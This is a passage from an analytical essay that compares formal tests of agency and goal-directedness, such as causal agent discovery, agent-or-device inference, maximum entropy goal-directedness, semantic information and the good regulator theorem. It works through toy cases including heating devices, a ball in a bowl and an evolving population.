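The trial-and-error learners also get information from outside, and they incur losses while they learn. The flies with the inverted stripe took up to 45 minutes to recover. The Skinnerian heating device, which learns from experience, usually perishes in its first bad round. If such losses count towards regret, neither controller has low regret under every change. The Popperian device, which plans ahead, can avoid the loss, but only if it can already work out what the new wiring will do. Broad success without losses from trial and error is therefore stronger evidence that the model is inside the controller.

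Even then, the model does not have to be a separate part of the controller. *General agents contain world models* proves that the policy encodes enough information to simulate the environment. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it resembles a simulation. An outsider could still extract the probabilities from the table by finding the goals at which the recommended action changes.

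The term "world model" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for predictors of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators, among other things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). The theorems concern information that somebody could recover from behaviour. To find out whether a network stores that information in one place, or uses it to compare possible actions before choosing, researchers must also examine its internal workings.

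## How far does the verdict depend on the modeller's choice of variables?

The ball in the bowl passes the causal test if the graph includes its height and fails otherwise. The test starts from a list of variables, which neither of the two algorithms supplies. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables, which they regard as a frame for modelling a system.

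### Leaving a variable out

Their example is a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. Three modellers include different variables, and the algorithms give them different labels:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
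| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the modeller leaves a utility variable out of the graph, the variables that directly cause it take its place as utilities. For example, survival becomes the utility when the graph of an evolving population omits the number of copies. Similarly, if the graph omits a decision, the variables it directly affects look like decisions.

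The first two rows seem to conflict but are consistent, because the thermometer's mechanism is a different thing in each graph. In the first graph, it is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer. A new temperature scale leaves that unchanged and changes the designer's rule for the blueprint instead. In the second graph, the mechanism is which thermometer the workshop produces, so the new scale changes it.

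Each label is reliable only while the parts of the world that the model leaves out stay the same. The third modeller, for example, thinks the designer just wants a certain kind of thermometer, and so cannot explain why a new temperature scale leads to a new blueprint.

The number of agents can change too. In the actor-critic system, the algorithms find two agents if the graph includes the critic's predictions, but only one in a coarser graph of the same system. This can affect a safety analysis. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worried that an analyst could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. Standard methods for reading incentives off that graph imply that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or reward, although in practice it is. Kenton and colleagues show that the coarser graph gives the right answer.

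### Dividing a system into policies and other variables

Ryan Carey objected in the forum discussion that a physical system is not already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Carey thought an analyst would have to know what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape it count as representations of the action's influence. The analyst needs these representations because an action cannot affect the earlier policy that produced it, so something else has to stand for its influence. Carey concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

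MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make a similar criticism, although two of the four also worked on *Discovering Agents*. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes to it. An analyst can represent essentially the same causal structure with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only in the version with them. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that needs no mechanism variables, but they say it too depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the analyst treats the policy's own actions as its goal.

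A heating device with a daily routine tests Everitt's reply that repeated episodes supply the division. Each day has ten rounds. In the first two, which are safe, the device turns the switch on once and off once, and records whether the room was warmer after "on" or after "off". For the other eight rounds, it follows policy A if the room was warmer after "on" and policy B if it was warmer after "off". If there was no difference, it tosses a coin to choose between the policies. It erases its record overnight.

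Suppose each round is an episode. If somebody permanently rewires the switch so that "on" cools, the device follows policy B in its eight working rounds instead of policy A. For the cut check, the experimenter makes the later temperature independent of the switch. The room may still be warmer after one trial than after the other, but the warmer trial is equally likely to be the one with the switch on or off. The device therefore ends up with each policy half the time, whatever temperatures the experimenter imposes. The policy passes the cut check, and the algorithms label the switch position a decision.

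Now suppose each day is an episode. The device begins every day in the same state and retains nothing it learned the day before. Its rule is to try both positions and then follow the policy the trials favour. This rule is the same whether "on" warms or cools, so the algorithms find no decision.

Rounds and days both repeat, so repetition alone does not determine which is the episode. Everitt's reply works for the mouse, which learns only between episodes. For the daily device, the modeller has to decide what counts as learning before choosing the episodes, and this is the division Carey said was missing.

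Leventov's case of a person who changes policy after a single event is harder still. The experimenter can shorten the episodes so that each change of policy falls between two of them, but also has to wait for the policy to settle before measuring it. If two people keep revising their plans in response to each other, their policies may never settle.

### One rule for every history

The daily device's behaviour in its working rounds fits in a small table, which leaves out the coin toss:

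| Record of the trials | Switch in a cold room | Switch in a hot room |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer after "on" | On | Off |
| Warmer after "off" | Off | On |

Rewiring the switch moves the device from the first row of the table to the second. This counts as adapting if each row is a policy, but not if the whole table is the policy, because the table stays the same.

An analyst can give the second description of any learner by treating everything it has sensed and done so far as its input. On this description, even a person who hears about the rewiring and acts differently has only received one more input. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines agents this way, as functions from histories to the probabilities of actions, and makes no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

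In the opposite direction, they also prove that any agent can be described, in infinitely many ways, as switching between other, often simpler, agents. For instance, the frozen device with policy A switches between "always on" and "always off" depending on the temperature. The choice of description can therefore make a learner look fixed or a frozen controller look adaptive.

The causal test works better on the frozen controller than on the learner. Suppose an analyst defines the frozen controller's policy as whichever of "always on" and "always off" it is currently using. After the rewiring, the controller uses "always on" more often because its room is cold more often. The same thing happens if the experimenter disconnects the switch and cools the room by other means, so this supposed policy fails the cut check. The check doesn't help with the learner, because if the whole table is the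 policy, there is no response to examine.

There are two reasons to resist the whole-table description. The first is that it would rule out all learners, as would a graph with separate nodes for every moment. The daily device's failure on this description therefore does not show that it lacks something other learners have.

The other reason is practical. Kenton and colleagues require a definite procedure for measuring every mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning systems that keep learning after deployment, models a learner that can never return to an earlier history, so nobody can observe what the same learner would have done with a different history. This counts against the description for people and animals, but not for a device that an experimenter can reset or a program they can copy. It would be odd if a person were an agent and an identically behaving program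 were not, merely because somebody could restart it.

### Four choices that make up a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that agency in general has this kind of dependence. They start by assuming that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a choice that facts about the system do not determine.

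For boundaries, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where an observer could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For the source of action, they rely on the fact that the causal test's result depends on which variables the modeller chooses. For goals, they describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. An observer could say that this is its goal, so some further principle is needed to rule out empty goals.

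Their claim about adaptivity is most directly relevant to the daily device. One observer may count any change in output as adaptation, while another counts only a change in the rule that maps inputs to outputs. By the first standard, even the frozen device adapts every time its room gets cold.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. Agency has no such general conversion, and they leave a formal definition of frames to later work. For the daily device, though, the conversion is simple, because a change of policy in one description is a change of input in the other.

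### What could limit the choice?

An analyst could fix the system's boundary before doing any experiments. This would stop the analyst from choosing whichever boundary gives the desired result, but it would not show which boundary is right. Suppose the daily device keeps its record in a notebook beside it. If the notebook is part of the device, the only input is the current temperature, and the device's response to that temperature depends on its trials. If the notebook is outside the device, the device senses it as a second input, and the device's rule never changes.

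Sometimes the way engineers build a system suggests an answer. Abel and colleagues (2023) point out that a neural network's weights can define its policy, while a training algorithm changes the weights. *Position* similarly separates policies from the learning rule that chooses among them. This division is less helpful for a network that adapts by using its history as input, because its response to a given temperature changes while its weights stay fixed.

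Stating a timescale removes more of the ambiguity. Suppose someone rewires the daily device's switch after the fifth round. Its response to a cold room stays the same for the rest of that day, then changes starting in the third round of the next day. The frozen device's response never changes. This is true whether or not anyone calls the difference a change of policy.

Some recent theories of agency make timescales explicit. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases its account of biological agency on the different timescales over which the constraints that make up an organism act, decay and form again. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to stated time horizons and choice of what counts as outside, and treats claims about agents as comparable only if these choices match.

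Another approach is to try several reasonable descriptions and trust only the results they share. In the forum discussion, Everitt expected that whether a system contains any agent at all would not depend on the level of detail, although he had no results to support this. *Discovering Agents* is more cautious and warns that the level of detail may matter. The examples so far support the warning:

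| Is there an agent? | Only settled behaviour in the graph | Every moment in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in the pipe | No | No |
| Frozen device with policy A | No | No |
| Daily device | Yes | No |
| Ball, with its height included | Yes | No |

The rules on variables exclude some graphs, such as one that uses the policy of a randomly drawn survivor, but they allow both of these kinds. No learner would count as an agent if a system had to pass in every reasonable graph, but the ball would count if passing in one were enough. Comparing descriptions confirms that the rock and the frozen device are not agents by themselves, but it does not distinguish the daily device from the ball.

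A ball's supposed goal and the law of motion differ in how well they predict its movement. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's view could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Someone who thinks the ball wants to be as low as possible will make a wrong prediction when it gets stuck in a shallow dip, while the law of motion predicts this correctly.

For the daily device, a complete table of histories would need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries for the tenth round alone, because ten temperatures and nine earlier switch positions could each take two values. A much shorter description is that the device finds out what the switch does and then keeps the room mild. Any summary short enough to be useful would probably have to include the trials and the choice between two policies, which would restore the distinction that the table removed.

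But usefulness depends partly on who is making the prediction. An engineer with the device's circuit diagram may not need to think about goals, while a visitor who knows only that it keeps rooms mild may find the idea of a goal very helpful.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise attempts to detect goals inside neural networks and the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, but some of their arguments also apply to the causal test.

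One argument is that goals can always be more specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. The same question arises for the daily device, whose goal could be a certain room temperature or only a certain sensor reading. If an experimenter makes the reading independent of the room, the device's choice of policy stops depending on the room's temperature, so the reading is its utility. A more detailed graph can therefore answer a more specific question. No finite series of experiments will answer every such question, so our knowledge of the goal will be incomplete, but the answers still do not depend on the observer.

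A second argument is that what analysts find depends partly on their simplifying assumptions. If two mice can each influence what the other does, working out the best behaviour for both soon becomes intractable, so analysts have to simplify, for example by assuming that the mice either cooperate or compete. This is a stronger objection to the causal test, because its theorem also assumes that agents respond to one another in a particular way.

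Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but they concede that the type of classifier may explain the failure. The result is therefore weak evidence that goals leave no recognisable trace in a network.

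A measurement can be objective once somebody has specified the model, even if it describes a relation between a system and that model. The modeller chooses the variables, boundary, episodes and interventions, but not the results of the experiments. If somebody rewires the switch overnight, the daily device survives its eight working rounds with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. The frozen device survives eight such rounds with probability 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. Someone who thinks the daily device changed its policy will predict the same numbers as someone who thinks it applied an unchanging rule to new data.

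They can also agree on how much the past influences each device. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as functions from histories to actions, but still measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions, which it calls plasticity. To calculate plasticity, an analyst has to specify the agent's inputs and outputs and a period of time. The analyst also has to say which side is the agent, because swapping inputs and outputs turns any agent into an environment.

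The two devices differ in whether an observer who knows the current temperature can use the trial results to better predict the next switch position. Suppose both wirings are equally likely and both devices go through the same two trials. The results then give the observer one bit of information about the daily device's next switch position and none about the frozen device's. This calculation is the same whether the record of the trials is part of the policy or an input to it. Plasticity is a broader quantity and does not separate the devices on its own, because the frozen device's actions also depend on the temperature it senses.

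## Do other tests of agency separate these cases better?

The causal test classifies a learning device as an agent by itself, but not a frozen device. It also classifies an evolving population as an agent, and even a ball in a bowl if the analyst includes the ball's height in the graph. A better test would exclude the ball but still count the learning device. Some alternative tests measure how well a goal predicts a system's behavior. Others measure whether information about its surroundings helps a system survive, or are based on its internal workings.

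### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's view of agents into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, then compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

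*G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability of the recorded behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and *D* is the same average over the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid that contained four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions predicted its path more than 900 times better than the device descriptions. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Triangles that ran in circles or turned whenever they met a wall counted as devices. Those device verdicts depend partly on the choice of goals, because the agent descriptions only allowed for the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. An observer who had included "stay away from walls" as a goal might have classified the triangle that turned at walls as an agent.

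The method handles the ball better than the causal test does. Orseau and colleagues point out that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while Newton's laws do. Likewise, wanting to be low does not explain how a ball rocks back and forth before it settles. An observer who records the whole path will therefore classify the ball as a device.

The heating device is harder to classify. Suppose the observer considers four device descriptions (policy A, policy B, always on and always off) and four possible goals (making the room mild, extreme, as warm as possible or as cold as possible). As long as "on" warms the room, each goal leads to the behavior in exactly one device description. Once a device with policy A has been observed in both a cold room and a hot one, only one device description and one goal fit its behavior. *G* and *D* are then both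 1/4, so the observer assigns probability one half to the device being an agent. If the observer had considered only the first two goals, the probability would be two thirds. Orseau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the thermostat, which they place on a "knife edge" between the agent and device descriptions.

A large frozen controller can clearly count as an agent when its descriptions as an agent and as a device are compared. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while describing it as an agent takes little more than "it wants to win". The causal test would not count the network by itself as an agent, because it is frozen.

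The odds change if the observer keeps recording while somebody rewires the switch. The frozen device keeps following policy A. No single goal fits its behaviour both before and after the change, so its probability of being an agent falls to zero. A learner whose goal is mild rooms changes to policy B. If we ignore the few rounds it needs to learn the new wiring, one goal fits its whole record and none of the four fixed rules does, so its probability rises to one. The prediction method separates the two devices well once its data include the causal test's experiment.

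Both results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues let an agent change its goal, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. An observer could therefore say that the frozen device started wanting extreme temperatures when it was rewired, although a switch at step 100 makes the agent description about a hundred times less likely. In the ideal version of the method, the device descriptions include every computable rule, each with a starting weight of 2^−*L*, where *L* is the length of its program in bits. A general planning program combined with a goal is one such rule, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a limit set by the length of the planner. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the answer depends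 on the observer.

An evolving population probably counts as a device, at least for an observer who knows how selection works. That observer can use the equation for the mix of policies to predict each policy's share in every generation after a rewiring, but can predict only roughly where the mix will end up from the goal of leaving many copies.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also judge a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, but their result is a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it for a given utility function, the analyst takes every average utility that a policy could achieve and finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of models that assume nothing about the system except how well it does. The analyst then picks the model *m* that best predicts the system's actions and compares it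 with guessing at random among the *k* available actions:

MEG = max over *m* of E[log *m*(action | reading) − log(1/*k*)].

The logarithms are natural, and if a system makes several decisions, the analyst adds up the terms.

In one example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives this direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse whose movements have no influence on whether it gets the cheese scores zero.

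In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG with the causal test. They count it as an advantage that MEG comes in degrees and that a program can compute it. In the causal test, some variables in the model already represent utilities, whereas in MEG a utility is a hypothesis about the system. The main drawback they name is that a MEG score may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured.

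With its original wiring, the frozen heating device always does what is best for its survival, so it scores 0.69, the same as a learner that has settled on policy A. After the rewiring, it always does what is worst for its survival and still scores 0.69, because behaviour that reliably minimises a utility is as predictable as behaviour that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that makes the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. With that version, the frozen device's score falls from 0.69 to −0.69 after the rewiring, while the learner's returns to 0.69 once it has adjusted. As with the agent-or-device method, telling the two apart requires rewiring the switch. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones in this way, but leave the extension to future work.

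The measure does worse on the ball than the causal test does. Suppose the ball could rest at any of 11 points, one centimetre apart, and utility is higher at lower points. The ball always rests at the lowest point, so it scores log 11 = 2.40, more than three times the perfect mouse's score. Dividing the same ten centimetres into millimetres gives 101 points and raises the score to 4.62. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the fineness of the variables matters. They recommend reading a score as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides, which makes it risky to compare scores between unlike systems.

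In one of their experiments, the evidence weakened even though the behaviour stayed optimal. They widened the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, and the best policy's score, measured against the task's own reward, fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The score fell because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

MEG also doesn't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action influences an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. The mouse on ice influences its chance of getting cheese only through its position, so it scores at least as high for position as for cheese, whereas the causal test labels only the cheese as its utility. MacDermott and colleagues consider their result useful because it lets an analyst find evidence of a distant goal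 without looking far into the future.

For the evolving population, we can treat the switch position of a randomly chosen device as the decision. When the mix has settled, 98.9 per cent of devices follow the better policy and the score for survival is 0.63. Two generations after a rewiring, the mix is almost even and the score is close to zero, but it then climbs back to 0.63. The score is therefore lowest in the middle of the adaptation that makes the population pass the causal test.

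### Information that helps a system survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from whether behaviour is good for the system itself, which neither of these methods considers. A system's state usually carries some information about its surroundings. To find out how much of that information matters, they imagine scrambling the match between system and surroundings, letting time run, and measuring how much this reduces the system's ability to stay in existence. Semantic information is the part that cannot be scrambled without affecting that ability.

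They illustrate this by moving things to new places. A rock moved to a different field is no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean carries on much as before. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where will probably starve if somebody moves it to another forest because, unlike the rock and the hurricane, it depends on information about its surroundings.

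Most of what a system's state reveals about its surroundings may be irrelevant to its survival. In a simulation by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food lies in one of five places in a row, and a creature in the middle starts out with all 2.32 bits of information about which one. It can reach any of the three nearest places at once, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them, and only 1.37 of those bits affect whether it lives.

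Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, which is information about its environment that helps it maintain its existence. For the heating device, existence can mean survival. Suppose half of all rounds start cold. With the original wiring, a device with policy A survives a round with probability 0.9. If a coin toss replaces its temperature reading, it does the right thing half the time and survives with probability 0.5, so the reading is worth 0.4. After the rewiring, the device survives with probability 0.1, and scrambling its reading would raise this to 0.5, so the reading is worth −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar case, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

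This improves on the causal test, which does not distinguish responses that help from those that harm. But a frozen device now has semantic information by itself. The *amount* is one bit both before and after the rewiring, since it depends only on whether information makes a difference, for better or worse. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether the amount or the value is the better guide to agency.

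They deliberately left a system's origin out of their definition, so it also does not separate learning from filtering. In the batch whose switches were wired by coin toss, policy and wiring matched in 90 per cent of survivors, so a survivor has a 0.82 chance of surviving the next round. Shuffling the survivors among the rooms lowers this to 0.5. The survivors' policies carry useful information about their rooms, although no device has learned anything.

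The definition can also miss learners. If a lottery decides which devices survive, a learner that seeks mild temperatures will still change its policy after a rewiring, but nothing it senses affects its survival, so it has no semantic information. A chess program that is kept running whether it wins or loses has none either.

Whether the ball fails depends on what it means for a ball to exist. If it only has to stay in one piece, the shape of the bowl makes no difference and the ball has no semantic information. But by default, Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure existence by how low the entropy of a system's state is, that is, how few states it is spread over. Suppose half of the bowls are lowest 5 centimetres to the left of centre and half are lowest 5 centimetres to the right. Each ball starts in the centre and moves a centimetre per step towards the lowest point. After five steps, it is in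 one of two places, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin toss instead decides at every step which bowl's slope acts on the ball, it may be in any of six places after five steps, with an entropy of about 2.2 bits. On the default measure, then, the information the ball gets from its own bowl helps it to exist.

A population can fail the test because it readapts so easily. If somebody swaps two settled populations between rooms with opposite wiring, the average chance of survival in the next round falls from about 0.89 to 0.11. But about 220 of the 2,000 devices survive, and with 20 copies each they more than refill the population. The information in the mix therefore matters a great deal to the members' survival but hardly affects whether the population continues to exist.

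### Equal information, opposite success

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove that one cannot tell whether a controller works from the amount of information passing through it. Their controllers face a random challenge, 0 or 1, and must produce the matching response. A sensor records the challenge in a memory, the memory determines an action, and the action determines the response. These three links fail 10, 5 and 10 per cent of the time. One controller takes the action its memory indicates, and the other takes the opposite action.

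| Controller | Information in each link (bits) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its memory | 0.53, 0.71, 0.53 | 78.8% |
| Does the opposite | 0.53, 0.71, 0.53 | 21.2% |

Reversing a controller's actions loses no information, so any measure based only on amounts of information gives the same value to a controller and its reversed version, such as policies A and B in the running example.

LuValle and colleagues prove that each link must still carry at least about 0.25 bits of information for the controller to succeed 78.8 per cent of the time. This holds only if the controller cannot predict the challenge, no single response works for every challenge, and the challenge cannot affect the response by another route. For example, a thick shell that protects an animal against every threat needs no information about those threats.

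Such information is also easy to find in systems that nobody would expect to be agents. LuValle and colleagues simulated 2,000 pairs of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by simple local rules. They flipped single cells and tracked how the disturbance spread between a block of ten cells and its surroundings. In 1,625 of the pairs, disturbances both crossed the block's boundary and persisted inside it, although the cells had no task.

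They propose to test organisms by comparing their survival with a channel intact and with it disrupted, but have not yet done so. For the heating device, disrupting the temperature reading would give the same +0.4 and −0.4 as before. With a real organism, the experimenter would also have to make sure that the disruption had not simply injured it.

### Regulators and their models

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. If they are right, one could look for agency by examining what a system represents. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that covers systems that can observe only part of their surroundings.

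An observer chooses a set of good states, such as room temperatures between 18 and 22 degrees. A controller is a good regulator if there are starting points from which it and its surroundings stay in the good set forever. The theorem is that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs update consistently with each new reading, and according to them, the controller and its surroundings always stay in the good set.

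A heating device with policy A controls a room that is at either 19 or 21 degrees. It reads 19 as cold and turns the switch on, which takes the room to 21. It reads 21 as hot and turns the switch off, which lets the room return to 19. The room stays in the good range, and an observer can treat the stored reading "cold" as the belief that the room is at 19 degrees. If somebody reverses the effects of the switch, the room leaves the range within two steps, whatever the starting point, so the device is no longer a good regulator. But Virgo and colleagues let an observer attribute beliefs about surroundings other than the real ones, so the observer can still say that the device mistakenly believes that "on" warms the room.

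This approach handles misinformation neatly, whereas the causal test can handle it only by asking what a system would do if suitably informed. It does not separate frozen controllers from learners, since both can have beliefs in this sense. It also does not exclude simple objects. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which is a good regulator because it keeps a door open. They call its model trivial, since a doorstop has only one state and the beliefs attributed to it never change. The ball is harder to dismiss because it rests on the left in some bowls and on the right in others, so the belief that an observer can attribute to it, that the lowest point is on the left, depends on its state. The mix of policies in a population could represent the wiring in the same way.

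Virgo and colleagues would not see this as a problem, because they regard such beliefs as part of a stance an observer may take. The observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and the set of states in which it achieves that goal. They suggest that in biology an observer could narrow the choice by counting the goal as achieved in the states where the system still exists.

### Adding an outcome model

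*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* stays closest to the causal test. By its definition, a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- It generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- When that relationship changes, it adapts in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

The last condition fills a gap in the algorithms of Kenton and colleagues, which detect that a policy has changed but not whether the change was an improvement. Requiring an outcome model excludes the ball, because its resting place changes with the bowl but it doesn't represent heights. A frozen device fails because it neither adapts nor represents what its switch does, and the paper excludes thermostats for this reason.

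Each condition comes in degrees. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp after failures ranks above a thermostat, and a person who can imagine what would have happened otherwise ranks above both. The paper places language models at the lowest level for outcome models, on the grounds that they hold only correlations between prompts and responses. This judgement dates from 2025, and the paper describes no measurement that could confirm or overturn it.

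The main weakness of the definition is that it does not explain how to tell whether a system represents outcomes. The daily device, which records whether the room was warmer after "on" or after "off", seems to qualify. The mutant flies that steered by trial and error probably do not, although they coped with an inverted connection. An evolving population adapts, but none of its devices contains a record of what switches do. The population would qualify only if its mix of policies counted as a representation, and by that standard the ball's resting place might count too.

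### Systems that maintain themselves

Functional agency concerns how a system reaches a goal, not where the goal comes from. The same paper contrasts it with a stronger requirement, from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), that an agent generate its own goals. In biology, the usual candidate for such a goal is the system's own continued existence.

*A Matter of Time* groups the account by Barandiaran and colleagues with others that identify agency with robust self-stabilisation, and considers this too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats are all stable in some way. The paper therefore sets a series of thresholds. An autonomous system produces and repairs the structures that keep it going. A cell does this with its enzymes and membranes, but a flame does not. A goal-directed system also steers towards conditions in which it can survive. The paper explicitly excludes mere relaxation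 to equilibrium, which is what the ball does. An agent must also adjust its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, using an internal organisation that it produces itself.

One of the measures the paper proposes looks at the parts of a system that turn signals into effects. It is the share of those parts that the system itself produces or maintains, with each part weighted by its importance for survival. A heating device scores zero, since a factory made both its sensor and its switch. A bacterium that builds its own receptors would score much higher. The paper presents its measures as a starting point for experiments and warns that none is sufficient alone.

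These requirements reject the ball and the frozen device, whichever variables the analyst uses to describe their behaviour. They also reject the learning device, which can adapt to any wiring, because it does not build or repair itself and its choice between two given policies counts only as adjustment within a fixed set of options. The same reasoning excludes a trained network that explores new problems, however flexible it is. Requirements this strict are better suited to identifying living things than to identifying systems that will change their behaviour when its consequences change.

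The evolving population also fails. Its members copy themselves, but the population does not anticipate anything, as its poor record with alternating wiring shows. *A Matter of Time* adds that selection can act on patterns long before any agents exist, provided that the patterns vary, persist to different degrees and can be rebuilt. On this view, selection can help produce agents without being an agent itself.

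### The four cases compared

Functional agency comes closest to excluding the ball and the frozen device while including the learner, but it relies on a notion of representation for which nobody has yet devised an experiment. The table is based on the set-ups above, and maximum entropy goal-directedness scores depend on how many options each system has.

| Test | Ball in a bowl | Frozen device | Learning device | Evolving population |
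|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test | Agent if its height is in the graph | Not by itself | Agent | Agent |
| Agent or device | Device | Even odds, then device after rewiring | Agent once it has adapted to rewiring | Probably device |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63, near zero while adapting |
| Semantic information | None if it only has to stay whole | Yes, harmful after rewiring | Yes, if its survival depends on it | Little, if it can regrow |
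| Good regulator theorem | Has a model | Has a model, mistaken after rewiring | Has a model | Has a model |
| Functional agency | No | No | Yes, if it represents outcomes | Probably not |
| Self-maintenance with anticipation | No | No | No | No |
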